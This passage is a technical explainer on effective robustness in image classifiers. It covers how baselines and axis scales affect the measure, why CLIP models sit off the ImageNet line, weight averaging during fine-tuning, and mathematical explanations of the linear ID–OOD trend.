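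Some pairs of synthetic and natural shifts had stronger correlations. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.61 with robustness on still frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 with robustness on those from YTBB-Robust. Robustness in one version of the brightness test had a correlation of 0.56 with robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with changed brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 on ImageNetV2, so a developer could not use this correlation to improve a model. No single synthetic test predicted robustness on all the natural shifts.

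### Specialised algorithms against standard training

Research on domain generalization, in which a model trains on data from several sources and is tested on another, led to a similar conclusion. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared standard training with eight specialised algorithms on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings per algorithm for each test source, repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks. Carefully tuned standard training matched or beat the specialised algorithms. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7%, while the best published result was 84.5%. They used a larger network than most earlier studies of PACS, which may account for part of that difference. Earlier comparisons could likewise have credited an algorithm with a gain that came from a better network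 or better tuning. In Taori and colleagues' terms, the specialised algorithms had little or no relative robustness over well-tuned standard training. Some of them might still have had effective robustness, if their ID accuracy was lower.

### Choosing the baseline models

A model's effective robustness depends on which other models define the line. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) fits its baseline to models fully fine-tuned on the task, so their effective robustness averages about zero. In the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch, so the same model could have positive effective robustness relative to one group's line and none relative to the other's.

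The ID test set can also be a poor match for some models' training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and on mixtures of the two. With CIFAR-10 as the ID test set, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the CIFAR-10 models seemed more robust instead. A model tends to score lower on a test set that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted accuracy on the new data and so raises its effective robustness.

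Shi and colleagues' solution is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once, which replaces the line with a plane:

logit(OOD accuracy) = a × logit(first ID accuracy) + b × logit(second ID accuracy) + c

On CIFAR-10.2, this reduced the average prediction error from 2.2 points to 0.95, and the ImageNet models' effective robustness fell to 0.6. Most of their advantage had come from the choice of test set. But the method needs a suitable test set for every training source and enough models to fit the plane, which is hard to arrange when a model's developer keeps the training data secret.

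Relative robustness has its own problem with baselines. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues asked which model to compare with when the new method is itself an architecture. In that case there is no "same model without the method", so a developer could make τ larger by choosing a weak baseline.

### Scaling the axes

The shape of the baseline matters as much as the models used to fit it. For ImageNetV2, Mania and Sra found that a straight line through the raw percentages is off by 4.4 points for one of 66 models, while the largest error on the probit scale is 1 point. The larger error is about twice the highest effective robustness in the ImageNetV2 table, so using the wrong scale could make an ordinary model look exceptionally robust.

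This choice also affects the worked example. If we draw a straight line in raw percentages through the CIFAR-10.2 predictions for 80% and 98% ID accuracy, it gives an OOD accuracy of 85.8% for a model with 95% ID accuracy. The model with 87% OOD accuracy would then have an effective robustness of 1.2 points instead of 3.4.

No single scale makes every plot linear. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted two separate lines to these results. Mania and Sra found that two joined lines fit the ImageNetV2 results about as well as the probit scale (R² of 0.997 against 0.998), so a good fit doesn't show that a scale is the right one. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found relations that stay curved after the probit transform in datasets with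 spurious features. On those datasets, a straight baseline would overstate the robustness of some ordinary models and understate that of others.

One reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues objected that it didn't say what to do if a future dataset failed to fit the line. Another replied that researchers could be expected to look at their results before fitting a line. That is reasonable, but it means that a measure that looks purely mechanical leaves room for judgment.

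### Beyond the range of the baseline models

The line's prediction is least reliable where there are few baseline models. The most accurate standard model in the 2020 study scored 84.7% on ImageNet, while EfficientNet-L2 scored 88.3%. Estimating EfficientNet-L2's effective robustness at 1.1 points therefore requires extending the line 3.6 points past the most accurate standard model. The ResNet-152's effective robustness of 2.1 points is a more reliable estimate, because many standard models have about the same ImageNet accuracy. Measuring effective robustness often requires such extrapolation, since the newest models are often more accurate than any baseline model.

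The same gain in points also closes a different share of the gap between OOD and ID accuracy depending on the model's ID accuracy. On the CIFAR-10.2 line, a gain of 3.4 points closes 21% of the gap for a model with 80% ID accuracy and 44% for one with 98%. A gain can also depend on the strength of the shift. *CNS-Bench* found in 2025 that differences between models grew as its images became more cartoon-like.

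Some recent work avoids fitting a line. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the paths of moving objects, scores each model against a simple baseline method and against the same model trained and tested without the shift. This needs far fewer models than fitting a line does, but neither reference is an ordinary model with the same ID accuracy, so the scores don't separate robustness from general accuracy the way effective robustness does.

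## Experiments on how pretraining and fine-tuning move models off the line

In the 2020 survey of ImageNet models, only larger and more diverse training data produced effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did so inconsistently. Developers usually provide such data by pretraining a model on a large general dataset. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on data for a particular task. Miller and colleagues tested whether this process moves a model off the line or only further along it, and found that the result depended on the task.

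"Accuracy on the Line" compared ImageNet models fine-tuned for three tasks with models trained from scratch. ID accuracy still means accuracy on the task's own test set, although the fine-tuned models also learned from ImageNet images. Pretraining raised both ID and OOD accuracy on all three tasks. The fine-tuned models fell on the same line as the models trained from scratch on the CIFAR-10 remakes and the satellite images, but followed a different line on the wildlife photographs.

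Miller and colleagues suggest that camera angles might explain the difference. ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, while the wildlife training photographs come from a limited set of cameras. A model that has learned to disregard viewpoint should be more accurate on photographs from a new camera. This would help less with satellite images, which are all taken looking straight down. Miller and colleagues did not test this conjecture or similar ones about lighting, background and pose.

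The researchers also tested zero-shot models, which are pretrained models applied to a task without training on that task's data. ImageNet covers the CIFAR-10 categories, so they could enlarge the CIFAR-10 images, feed them to ImageNet models and consider only the relevant categories. These models formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal. They had trained on neither CIFAR-10 nor its remake, so their training should not have favoured the original images. This suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual drop. But the zero-shot models still did worse on the remake, so its images are probably also harder for current methods, even though humans score about the same on both sets.

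### CLIP and the ImageNet line

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learns from web images and their captions. One network turns images into vectors and another does the same for text. Training makes each image's vector similar to its own caption's vector and dissimilar to the vectors of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of sentences such as "a photo of a lemon", one for each category, and picks the closest.

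On the CIFAR-10 remake, Miller and colleagues found that two CLIP models were only slightly above the usual line, and below the zero-shot ImageNet models. CLIP's advantage was much larger on ImageNet's natural shifts. Every zero-shot CLIP model had effective robustness there, and the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted data was up to 75% smaller than for standard models.

The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as a ResNet-101. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, list its ImageNetV2 accuracy as 70.1%. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* gives this line for standard models:

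logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.2%, for which the line predicts 64.2% on ImageNetV2. Its actual accuracy on ImageNetV2 was 5.9 points higher than predicted, and this difference is its effective robustness. No model in the earlier ImageNetV2 table had an effective robustness above 2.1 points.

Most of this advantage disappeared when CLIP learned from ImageNet's own training images. Radford and colleagues kept the image network fixed and fitted a logistic regression classifier to its vectors. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years. Average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly, with drops of 4.7 points on artistic renditions, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy on ImageNetV2 rose to 75.9%, but the line predicts 75.8% at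 the new ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness there was close to zero.

When trained on 16 labelled images per category, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was already less robust. As Radford and colleagues added more images, up to the full training set, its ImageNet accuracy rose and its effective robustness fell.

Part of CLIP's measured robustness also came from its flexible category names. The video test sets have a "person" category, which ImageNet lacks, so a standard model gets credit for answering "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", while CLIP can use the word "person". Using each test set's own names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of large gains on a few test sets. This increase reflects a better match between categories and is weak evidence of how well CLIP recognises unfamiliar images.

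### Which part of CLIP's training matters

CLIP differed from standard ImageNet models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the sentences used at test time, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes others apart. They ruled out the number of images based on the earlier experiments with subsets of ImageNet.

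To test whether training on captions explained CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a CLIP-style model on the images with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same images with category labels. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most shifts, and neither approached the robustness of the original CLIP. Starting the CLIP-style model with CLIP's own trained text network raised accuracy but added no effective robustness.

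Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs. CLIP models trained on this collection have effective robustness. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the photographs alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category, which they found by simple text matching. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and averaged 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

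The remaining two candidates did no better. In over a hundred experiments with different test-time sentences, some versions raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, just as replacing some answers with random guesses would. Models trained with contrastive losses on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. Their experiments changed the captions while holding the images fixed, so they are strong evidence against captions as a direct cause. Captions still matter indirectly, since they let developers use varied web images without labelling them by hand. The experiments are less informative about which property of the images matters. The models were also much weaker than the original CLIP, and those trained on YFCC-15M had less than half its ImageNet accuracy.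 *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern with more datasets. Zero-shot models were robust after pretraining on any of six large image collections, but not after pretraining on the captioned ImageNet images.

### The rise and fall of effective robustness during fine-tuning

Varied pretraining data cannot be enough to keep a model off the line, because CLIP had the same pretraining before and after its adaptation to ImageNet. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues tracked the change by testing models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some models were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Others were pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million labelled images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

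Effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning, peaked, and then faded as the model converged. Accuracy on both the old and the new images increased throughout, but in the later stage OOD accuracy rose by less than the line predicts for the gain in ID accuracy. Models that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. This rise and fall occurred whether the researchers updated the whole network or only its last layer, and across learning rates and loss functions. It is also consistent with the earlier CIFAR-10 result, since the fine-tuned models that Miller and colleagues found on the line had finished training.

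Effective robustness peaked higher in larger networks and in networks pretrained on larger and more diverse datasets. With random samples of JFT, the peak rose with sample size and then levelled off, perhaps because the number of training steps was fixed. Fine-tuning on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave higher effective robustness than using 5,000 random ones, but lower final accuracy.

Andreassen and colleagues also tested a JFT model without fine-tuning by matching JFT's categories to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower than CLIP's, but it had about the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2. JFT has category labels instead of captions, so this result supports the finding that captions are unnecessary. The YFCC classifier kept its robustness after fine-tuning on YFCC photographs. Together, the two results suggest that models lose robustness because of long training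 on the ID data, not because of fine-tuning itself.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether models lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget what they learned in pretraining. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not help the model retain effective robustness. Keeping the original 1,000 output categories did not help either, nor did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

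After fine-tuning, one JFT model fell back to the line on ImageNetV2 but kept some effective robustness on ObjectNet and on artistic renditions. *Interpreting CLIP* likewise found that CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet were less robust than zero-shot ones but still had a significant advantage.

At their peak, these models also got some images right that standard models got wrong. Every standard model in the collection misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. The best JFT model classified about 10% of these correctly, or 237 images, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The 237 images came from 198 categories, and the researchers saw no pattern in them.

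### Averaging the weights before and after

A developer could stop fine-tuning early, but this would give up ID accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues instead fine-tune CLIP fully and then average its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the zero-shot model:

new weights = (1 − α) × zero-shot weights + α × fine-tuned weights

This is the zero-shot model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Averaging two independently trained networks usually gives a useless model, but here the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the whole path between them. The table gives results for the best CLIP model with α = 0.5. The predictions use the ImageNetV2 line above.

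| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness | Average over five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.7% | +5.8 | 73.4% |
| Only the last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 75.5% | +0.3 | 72.6% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.9% | −0.1 | 68.6% |
| Average of first and third rows | 86.8% | 79.5% | 77.7% | +1.8 | 76.9% |

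Averaging raised accuracy on the shifted data by 8.3 points over the fine-tuned model, and ImageNet accuracy rose too. On ImageNetV2, it recovered about a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness (1.8 of 5.8 points). The 1.8 is less certain than the 5.8 because the last three predictions extend the line beyond the accuracy of the models used to fit it. Averaging also improved OOD accuracy on six other shifts, including by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 on wildlife photographs, while lowering ID accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

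Wortsman and colleagues found a clue to why this works in the simpler case where only the last layer changes, so that averaging the two models' weights is the same as averaging their outputs. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images, so the average tended to follow whichever model was more accurate on those images. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) uses the same technique for another purpose. It averages early and late versions of a language model to keep its answers to mathematics problems varied, and does not test effective robustness.

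In the fine-tuning experiments, two learning rates produced CLIP models whose ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points but whose accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. Choosing settings by ID accuracy could therefore make a fine-tuned model much worse on new data, and its ID accuracy would not show the drop.

### A property that predicts better than ID accuracy

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out Of Line*, looked for another property that would predict OOD accuracy for such models. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The phases carry most of the information about edges and shapes. The researchers took pairs of test images and shifted the first image's phases towards the second's in 100 steps, keeping the amplitudes fixed. They measured how rapidly the model's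 predictions fluctuated over these steps. They also repeated the experiment changing only the amplitudes.

They applied this to 33 CLIP models, made by averaging zero-shot and fine-tuned weights in different proportions. The table shows how much of the variation in OOD accuracy each property accounts for.

| OOD test set | R² using ImageNet accuracy | R² using sensitivity to phase |
|---|---|---|
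| ImageNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Sketches | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| ObjectNet | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.42 | 0.97 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.31 | 0.93 |

CLIP models with steadier predictions had higher OOD accuracy. This doesn't establish that steadiness causes robustness. All 33 models came from three CLIP networks, so any other property that changes smoothly during fine-tuning might predict OOD accuracy equally well. For non-CLIP models, ImageNet accuracy remained the better predictor on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, with R² values of 1.00 and 0.97. No property was the best predictor for every group of models and every shift.

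### Two in-distribution test sets

These measurements of CLIP all use ImageNet as the ID test set, although zero-shot CLIP never trained on it. Shi and colleagues object that "ID" has no single meaning when models have different training data. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M and found, as with CIFAR-10, that which models did better depended on the choice of ID test set. The YFCC models mostly did better on ImageNetV2 when the two groups were matched on ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly did better when the groups were matched on accuracy on held-out YFCC photographs.

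A made-up example shows how their remedy, a plane fitted to both ID accuracies, resolves the contradiction. Suppose the fitted plane is:

logit(OOD accuracy) = 0.5 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) + 0.5 × logit(web accuracy) − 0.5

Web accuracy here means accuracy on held-out images from a web collection. A model with 70% ImageNet accuracy and 50% web accuracy has logits of 0.847 and 0, so the right-hand side is 0.424 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.076, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 48.1%. The same calculation gives the other predictions below. This example assumes all four models score exactly what the plane predicts.

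| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Web accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ImageNet | 70% | 50% | 48.1% |
| B | ImageNet | 80% | 70% | 64.9% |
| C | Web images | 50% | 70% | 48.1% |
| D | Web images | 70% | 80% | 64.9% |

Someone who looks only at ImageNet accuracy would compare A with D and conclude that the web images add 16.8 points of robustness, while someone who looks only at web accuracy would compare B with C and attribute the same gain to ImageNet. When the regression includes both accuracies, all four models have an effective robustness of zero. A fifth model with D's two ID accuracies and an OOD accuracy of 70% would have an effective robustness of 5.1 points.

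To fit planes to real data, Shi and colleagues trained models on ImageNet, web images and mixtures of the two. Models trained on the mixtures have combinations of the two accuracies that models trained on either source alone don't. The web images came from YFCC and LAION, a public collection of captioned images. These images have no category labels, so the researchers made ID test sets by matching captions to ImageNet category names.

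On four natural shifts, the LAION models averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness with ImageNet as the only ID test set and 0.00 with both ID test sets. The YFCC models' average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The figures with ImageNet alone understate the original advantage, because the baseline was fitted to all the models together and the ImageNet models were below it. The difference between the LAION and ImageNet models was about 11 points with one ID test set and almost zero with two. On artistic renditions, R² rose from 0.216 with one ID accuracy to 0.982 with two.

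The plane was bound to pass fairly close to the CLIP models because the fit included them, so Shi and colleagues also tested models they had left out. For OpenCLIP models (an open reproduction of CLIP) trained on LAION, effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 on average, and from 39.8 to 7.5 on artistic renditions. Models with averaged weights still had 4.7 points on average and 10.2 on sketches. The correction therefore removes most of the apparent advantage, but not all of it on every test set.

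Nobody can apply this correction fully to the original CLIP, because its training data is private. The correction casts doubt on the idea that CLIP handles unfamiliar data better than its accuracy on familiar data would suggest. But a developer who needs to classify sketches can still expect better results from CLIP than from an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Training images that resemble the test images

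CLIP's training images, like the larger datasets in the 2020 survey, may have included sketches and paintings similar to those in the test sets. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for near-copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The search did not measure the effect of images that are similar but not copies, such as a training sketch of one dog that can help the model recognize a test sketch of another.

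Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing images from the training data and retraining CLIP. They began with about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set, and measured how similar two images were by the closeness of the vectors an existing CLIP model assigned to them. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

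Deleting the closely matching images lowered accuracy on sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. The ImageNet line predicts about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so those images explain only about 5 points of a 36-point advantage. The corresponding deletion for ImageNetV2 made almost no difference, with effective robustness at 3.9 points before and after, measured against the line used above.

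This experiment left many sketches in the training data, as long as they weren't too close to a test sketch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a stricter test that sorts LAION images into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings. At every scale tested, CLIP models trained only on the natural photographs did much worse on renditions than models trained on equally large samples of ordinary LAION data. Replacing some photographs with renditions strongly affected accuracy. The two results are compatible because CLIP doesn't need a close match for each test sketch, but much of its advantage on sketches and art depends on training on other sketches and art.

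CLIP's advantage is also limited to certain kinds of shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP had effective robustness on all seven natural shifts from ImageNet, but generally did no better than standard models on the benchmark's other tests. Radford and colleagues had already found that CLIP classified 88% of handwritten digits correctly, fewer than logistic regression on the raw pixels. They searched its training data and found almost no similar images.

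## Mathematical explanations of the linear trend

Surveys and fine-tuning experiments show which models fall on the line, but not why the line exists. Researchers have described several simplified mathematical settings in which such a line appears.

The earliest explanations come close to assuming the linear trend. In 2018, Recht and colleagues modeled a test set as a mixture of easy and hard images and assumed that the distribution shift changes the proportions. Suppose every classifier makes three times as many errors on hard images as on easy ones, and that hard images make up 20% of the old test set and 50% of the new one. A classifier with an error rate of e on easy images then has an error rate of 0.8e + 0.2 × 3e = 1.4e on the old set and 0.5e + 0.5 × 3e = 2e on the new one. The new error rate is 1.43 times the old one for every classifier, so plotting one against the other gives a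 straight line, though in raw percentages instead of probit units.

Their 2019 paper replaced the two kinds of image with a continuous scale of hardness and gave each classifier a single skill level. If hardness follows a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation v, and a classifier of skill s correctly classifies an image of hardness h with probability Φ(s − h), its accuracy is Φ((s − m)/√(1 + v²)). The probit of accuracy is then a linear function of skill on each test set, so the two accuracies form a straight line when plotted on probit axes. Miller and colleagues object that it is unclear what hardness corresponds to in real images. Because each classifier has a single skill level, the model also implies that any two classifiers with equal ID accuracy have equal OOD accuracy.

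### Two Gaussian classes

Miller and colleagues therefore derived the accuracies from a model of the data. In this model, each input is a list of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs with label y scatter around the point yμ, with independent normal noise of variance σ² in every coordinate. In the new source, the centres move from ±μ to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and the standard deviation of the noise changes from σ to γσ. α stretches or shrinks the gap between the classes, and β is the distance that the centres move in the random direction.

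A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. If θ is the list of weights, the answer is right when y(θ·x) is positive. That quantity follows a normal distribution with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. So:

ID accuracy = Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖))

The quantity in brackets is the classifier's scaled margin, the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary in standard deviations of the noise. Taking the probit of the accuracy recovers this margin exactly, which makes the probit the natural scale for this problem. Putting the new centres and the new noise into the same formula gives:

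Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × overlap

The overlap is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. Without the last term, every linear classifier would fall exactly on a line with slope α/γ. The last term differs between classifiers and could move any of them off the line, but it is nearly always tiny when d is large. The squares of Δ's coordinates add up to 1 and no direction is special, so the squared overlap with any fixed direction averages 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.003 in 100,000. The probability that it exceeds z in size is at most 2exp(−dz²/2). It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier's distance from the line in probit units is at most:

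(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

For example, let α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.282. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.897, which converts back to an OOD accuracy of 81.5%. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the deviation from this prediction is at most 0.004 probit units for d = 100,000, or about a tenth of a percentage point. For d = 100 it is at most 0.14, so OOD accuracy could be anywhere from 77.7% to 84.9%. The limit grows slowly with the number of classifiers. For d = 100,000, covering 1,000 classifiers at once raises it from 0.004 to 0.007.

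The theorem requires θ to be independent of Δ. Any procedure that trains only on ID data meets this requirement, whatever its loss function, settings or number of examples. This fits the earlier finding that such choices move CIFAR-10 models along the line.

Miller and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100,000 and the same α, β and γ, but much less noise (σ = 0.032) and a μ of length 1. Dividing by a smaller σ raises the 95% limit to 0.14, even in that many dimensions. The accuracies of logistic and ridge regression, two linear methods, still agreed well with the predicted line. Nearest neighbours and random forests also followed it, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

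The theoretical line has no intercept, so it always passes through 50% on both axes. The fitted line for CIFAR-10.2, however, has an intercept of −0.287, so it gives 38.7% OOD accuracy at 50% ID accuracy. A model with two equally common classes is too simple to account for this intercept.

### What breaks the Gaussian result

The line disappears if someone chooses the shift after seeing the classifier. In one simulation, Miller and colleagues pointed the shift against one linear classifier, with an overlap of −0.03. That is about ten times the typical size of a random overlap in 100,000 dimensions, but because the noise is so small, it lowers the classifier's OOD accuracy by 0.47 probit units. At 90% ID accuracy, its OOD accuracy would be about 66% instead of 81.5%. Adversarial attacks on real images have a similar effect. Against a common attack that changes every pixel slightly, CIFAR-10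 networks with standard training score between 0% and 10%. An adversarially trained network can score about 65% while still classifying 91% of unaltered images correctly, so no single line fits both kinds of network.

Pretraining data can also carry information about Δ. To simulate this, Miller and colleagues added 0, 50 or 100 training examples from a third source whose centres had also moved in the direction of Δ. The extra examples raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy, and classifiers trained with the same number of extra examples roughly followed their own line. These separate lines resemble the one that ImageNet-pretrained models follow on the wildlife photographs, though the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

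A third cause is a change in the shape of the noise. Real features differ in how much they vary, and adding the same amount of noise to all of them does the most harm to classifiers that rely on the features that vary least. The made-up example below compares two classifiers, each using one feature. Equal noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for both features. Matched noise has a variance equal to a quarter of each feature's variance.

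| Feature used | Distance of class centres from zero | Standard deviation | ID accuracy | Accuracy with equal noise | Accuracy with matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.1 | 0.1 | 84.1% | 57.8% | 81.4% |
| Variable | 1 | 1 | 84.1% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Let Σ be the covariance of the original noise, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Adding independent noise of variance s² to every coordinate divides a classifier's probit accuracy by the square root of 1 + s²‖θ‖²/(θᵀΣθ). This factor is the same for all classifiers only if the original noise has equal variance in every direction. If the shift multiplies Σ by a constant, every probit accuracy changes by the same factor and the linear trend holds.

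Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on CIFAR-10. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs vary more in broad patches of light and dark than in fine detail. Independent noise on every pixel lacks this structure. When the researchers added such noise to the test images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 for the same models when the noise had similar strength but the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images.

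This is good evidence that the shape of the covariance matters, since the experiment came from the theory and the result matched the prediction. But the experiment tested only one kind of corruption, and 0.93 is well below the 0.99 or more on the CIFAR-10 remakes. Miller and colleagues say that a full theory would also explain why artificial fog produces a precise line while plain noise does not. They found that many corruptions produce straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, but have no explanation for this.

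### Nested errors

Mania and Sra consider only which images each model gets right, and make no assumptions about how the data look or how the classifiers work. Their central quantity is the dominance probability, the chance that the less accurate of two models gets an image right and the more accurate one gets it wrong. If it is zero, the errors are nested, meaning the more accurate model gets right every image that the other does. The table shows three ways the correct answers of two models, with 70% and 80% accuracy, could overlap on a test set.

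| Relation between errors | Both right | Only the 70% model right | Only the 80% model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 70% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Mostly nested | 65% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Independent | 56% | 14% | 24% | 6% |

The second column of figures is the dominance probability. Mania and Sra's first condition is that it is small for every pair of models.

Their second condition limits the shift. Take any three models and any pattern of right and wrong answers, such as "the first is wrong and the other two are right". If the pattern has probability p on the old data and q on the new data, then q must satisfy:

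(1 − δ₁)p − ν₁ ≤ q ≤ (1 + δ₂)p + ν₂

Here δ₁ and δ₂ limit the proportional change, and ν₁ and ν₂ allow a small additional change. The condition excludes the patterns in which all three models are right or all three are wrong, because a change in how often these patterns occur shifts all three accuracies equally and cannot make a linear trend nonlinear.

Three nested models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% illustrate why the two conditions produce a line. The better two both get right a group of images, 10% of the total, that the weakest gets wrong, and the best model alone gets another 10% right. If both groups shrink to 8% on the new data, OOD accuracy rises by 8 points from each model to the next, and the three models lie exactly on a line. If the first group shrinks to 7% and the second grows to 13%, the middle model falls 3 points below the line through the other two. Mania and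 Sra prove a general limit on this distance, and show with examples that neither condition is enough on its own. The three cases below all start from these ID accuracies.

| Errors | Shift | OOD accuracies | Distance of middle model from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | Unlimited | 50%, 90%, 90% | 20 points |
| Independent | Within the limits measured for ImageNetV2 | 64.6%, 57.3%, 82.6% | 16.3 points |
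| Nested | Within the limits measured for ImageNetV2 | Any that the limits allow | At most 5.5 points |

Mania and Sra checked the conditions on 66 ImageNet models with accuracies from 21% to 83%. Every dominance probability was below 9%, and 76% of them were below 5%. The dominance probabilities were smallest for pairs of models far apart in accuracy. For the second condition, they compared the probabilities of 274,560 patterns on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. If a pattern had probability p on ImageNet, its probability on ImageNetV2 was between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008, so it could change by about a third. For 95% of the patterns, it was between p − 0.005 and 1.25p + 0.005.

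In a numerical search with dominance probabilities of up to 5% and the wider range, the middle of three such models was at most 8.4 points from the line through the other two. Moving the line closer to the middle model halves this to 4.2 points. This bound is tight enough to explain a rough line in raw percentages, but real ImageNet models stay within 1 point of the probit line. Mania and Sra note that the probit curve runs close to the lower edge of what their narrower range allows, and suggest that its excellent fit might be a coincidence.

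The check went less well on CIFAR-10, where the upper limit had to be 2.7p + 0.02. That limit gives a poor guarantee, even though the CIFAR-10 remake has one of the most precise lines. Patterns that were rare on the old test set caused most of the difficulty. The proof allows some violations of the two conditions, but the result suggests that the conditions are stricter than a line requires. Developers also can't use them to predict whether a line will hold, because measuring q requires labels for the new data.

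### Whether language models' errors are nested

Recent studies of language models bear on the first condition, though none measured dominance probabilities directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers.

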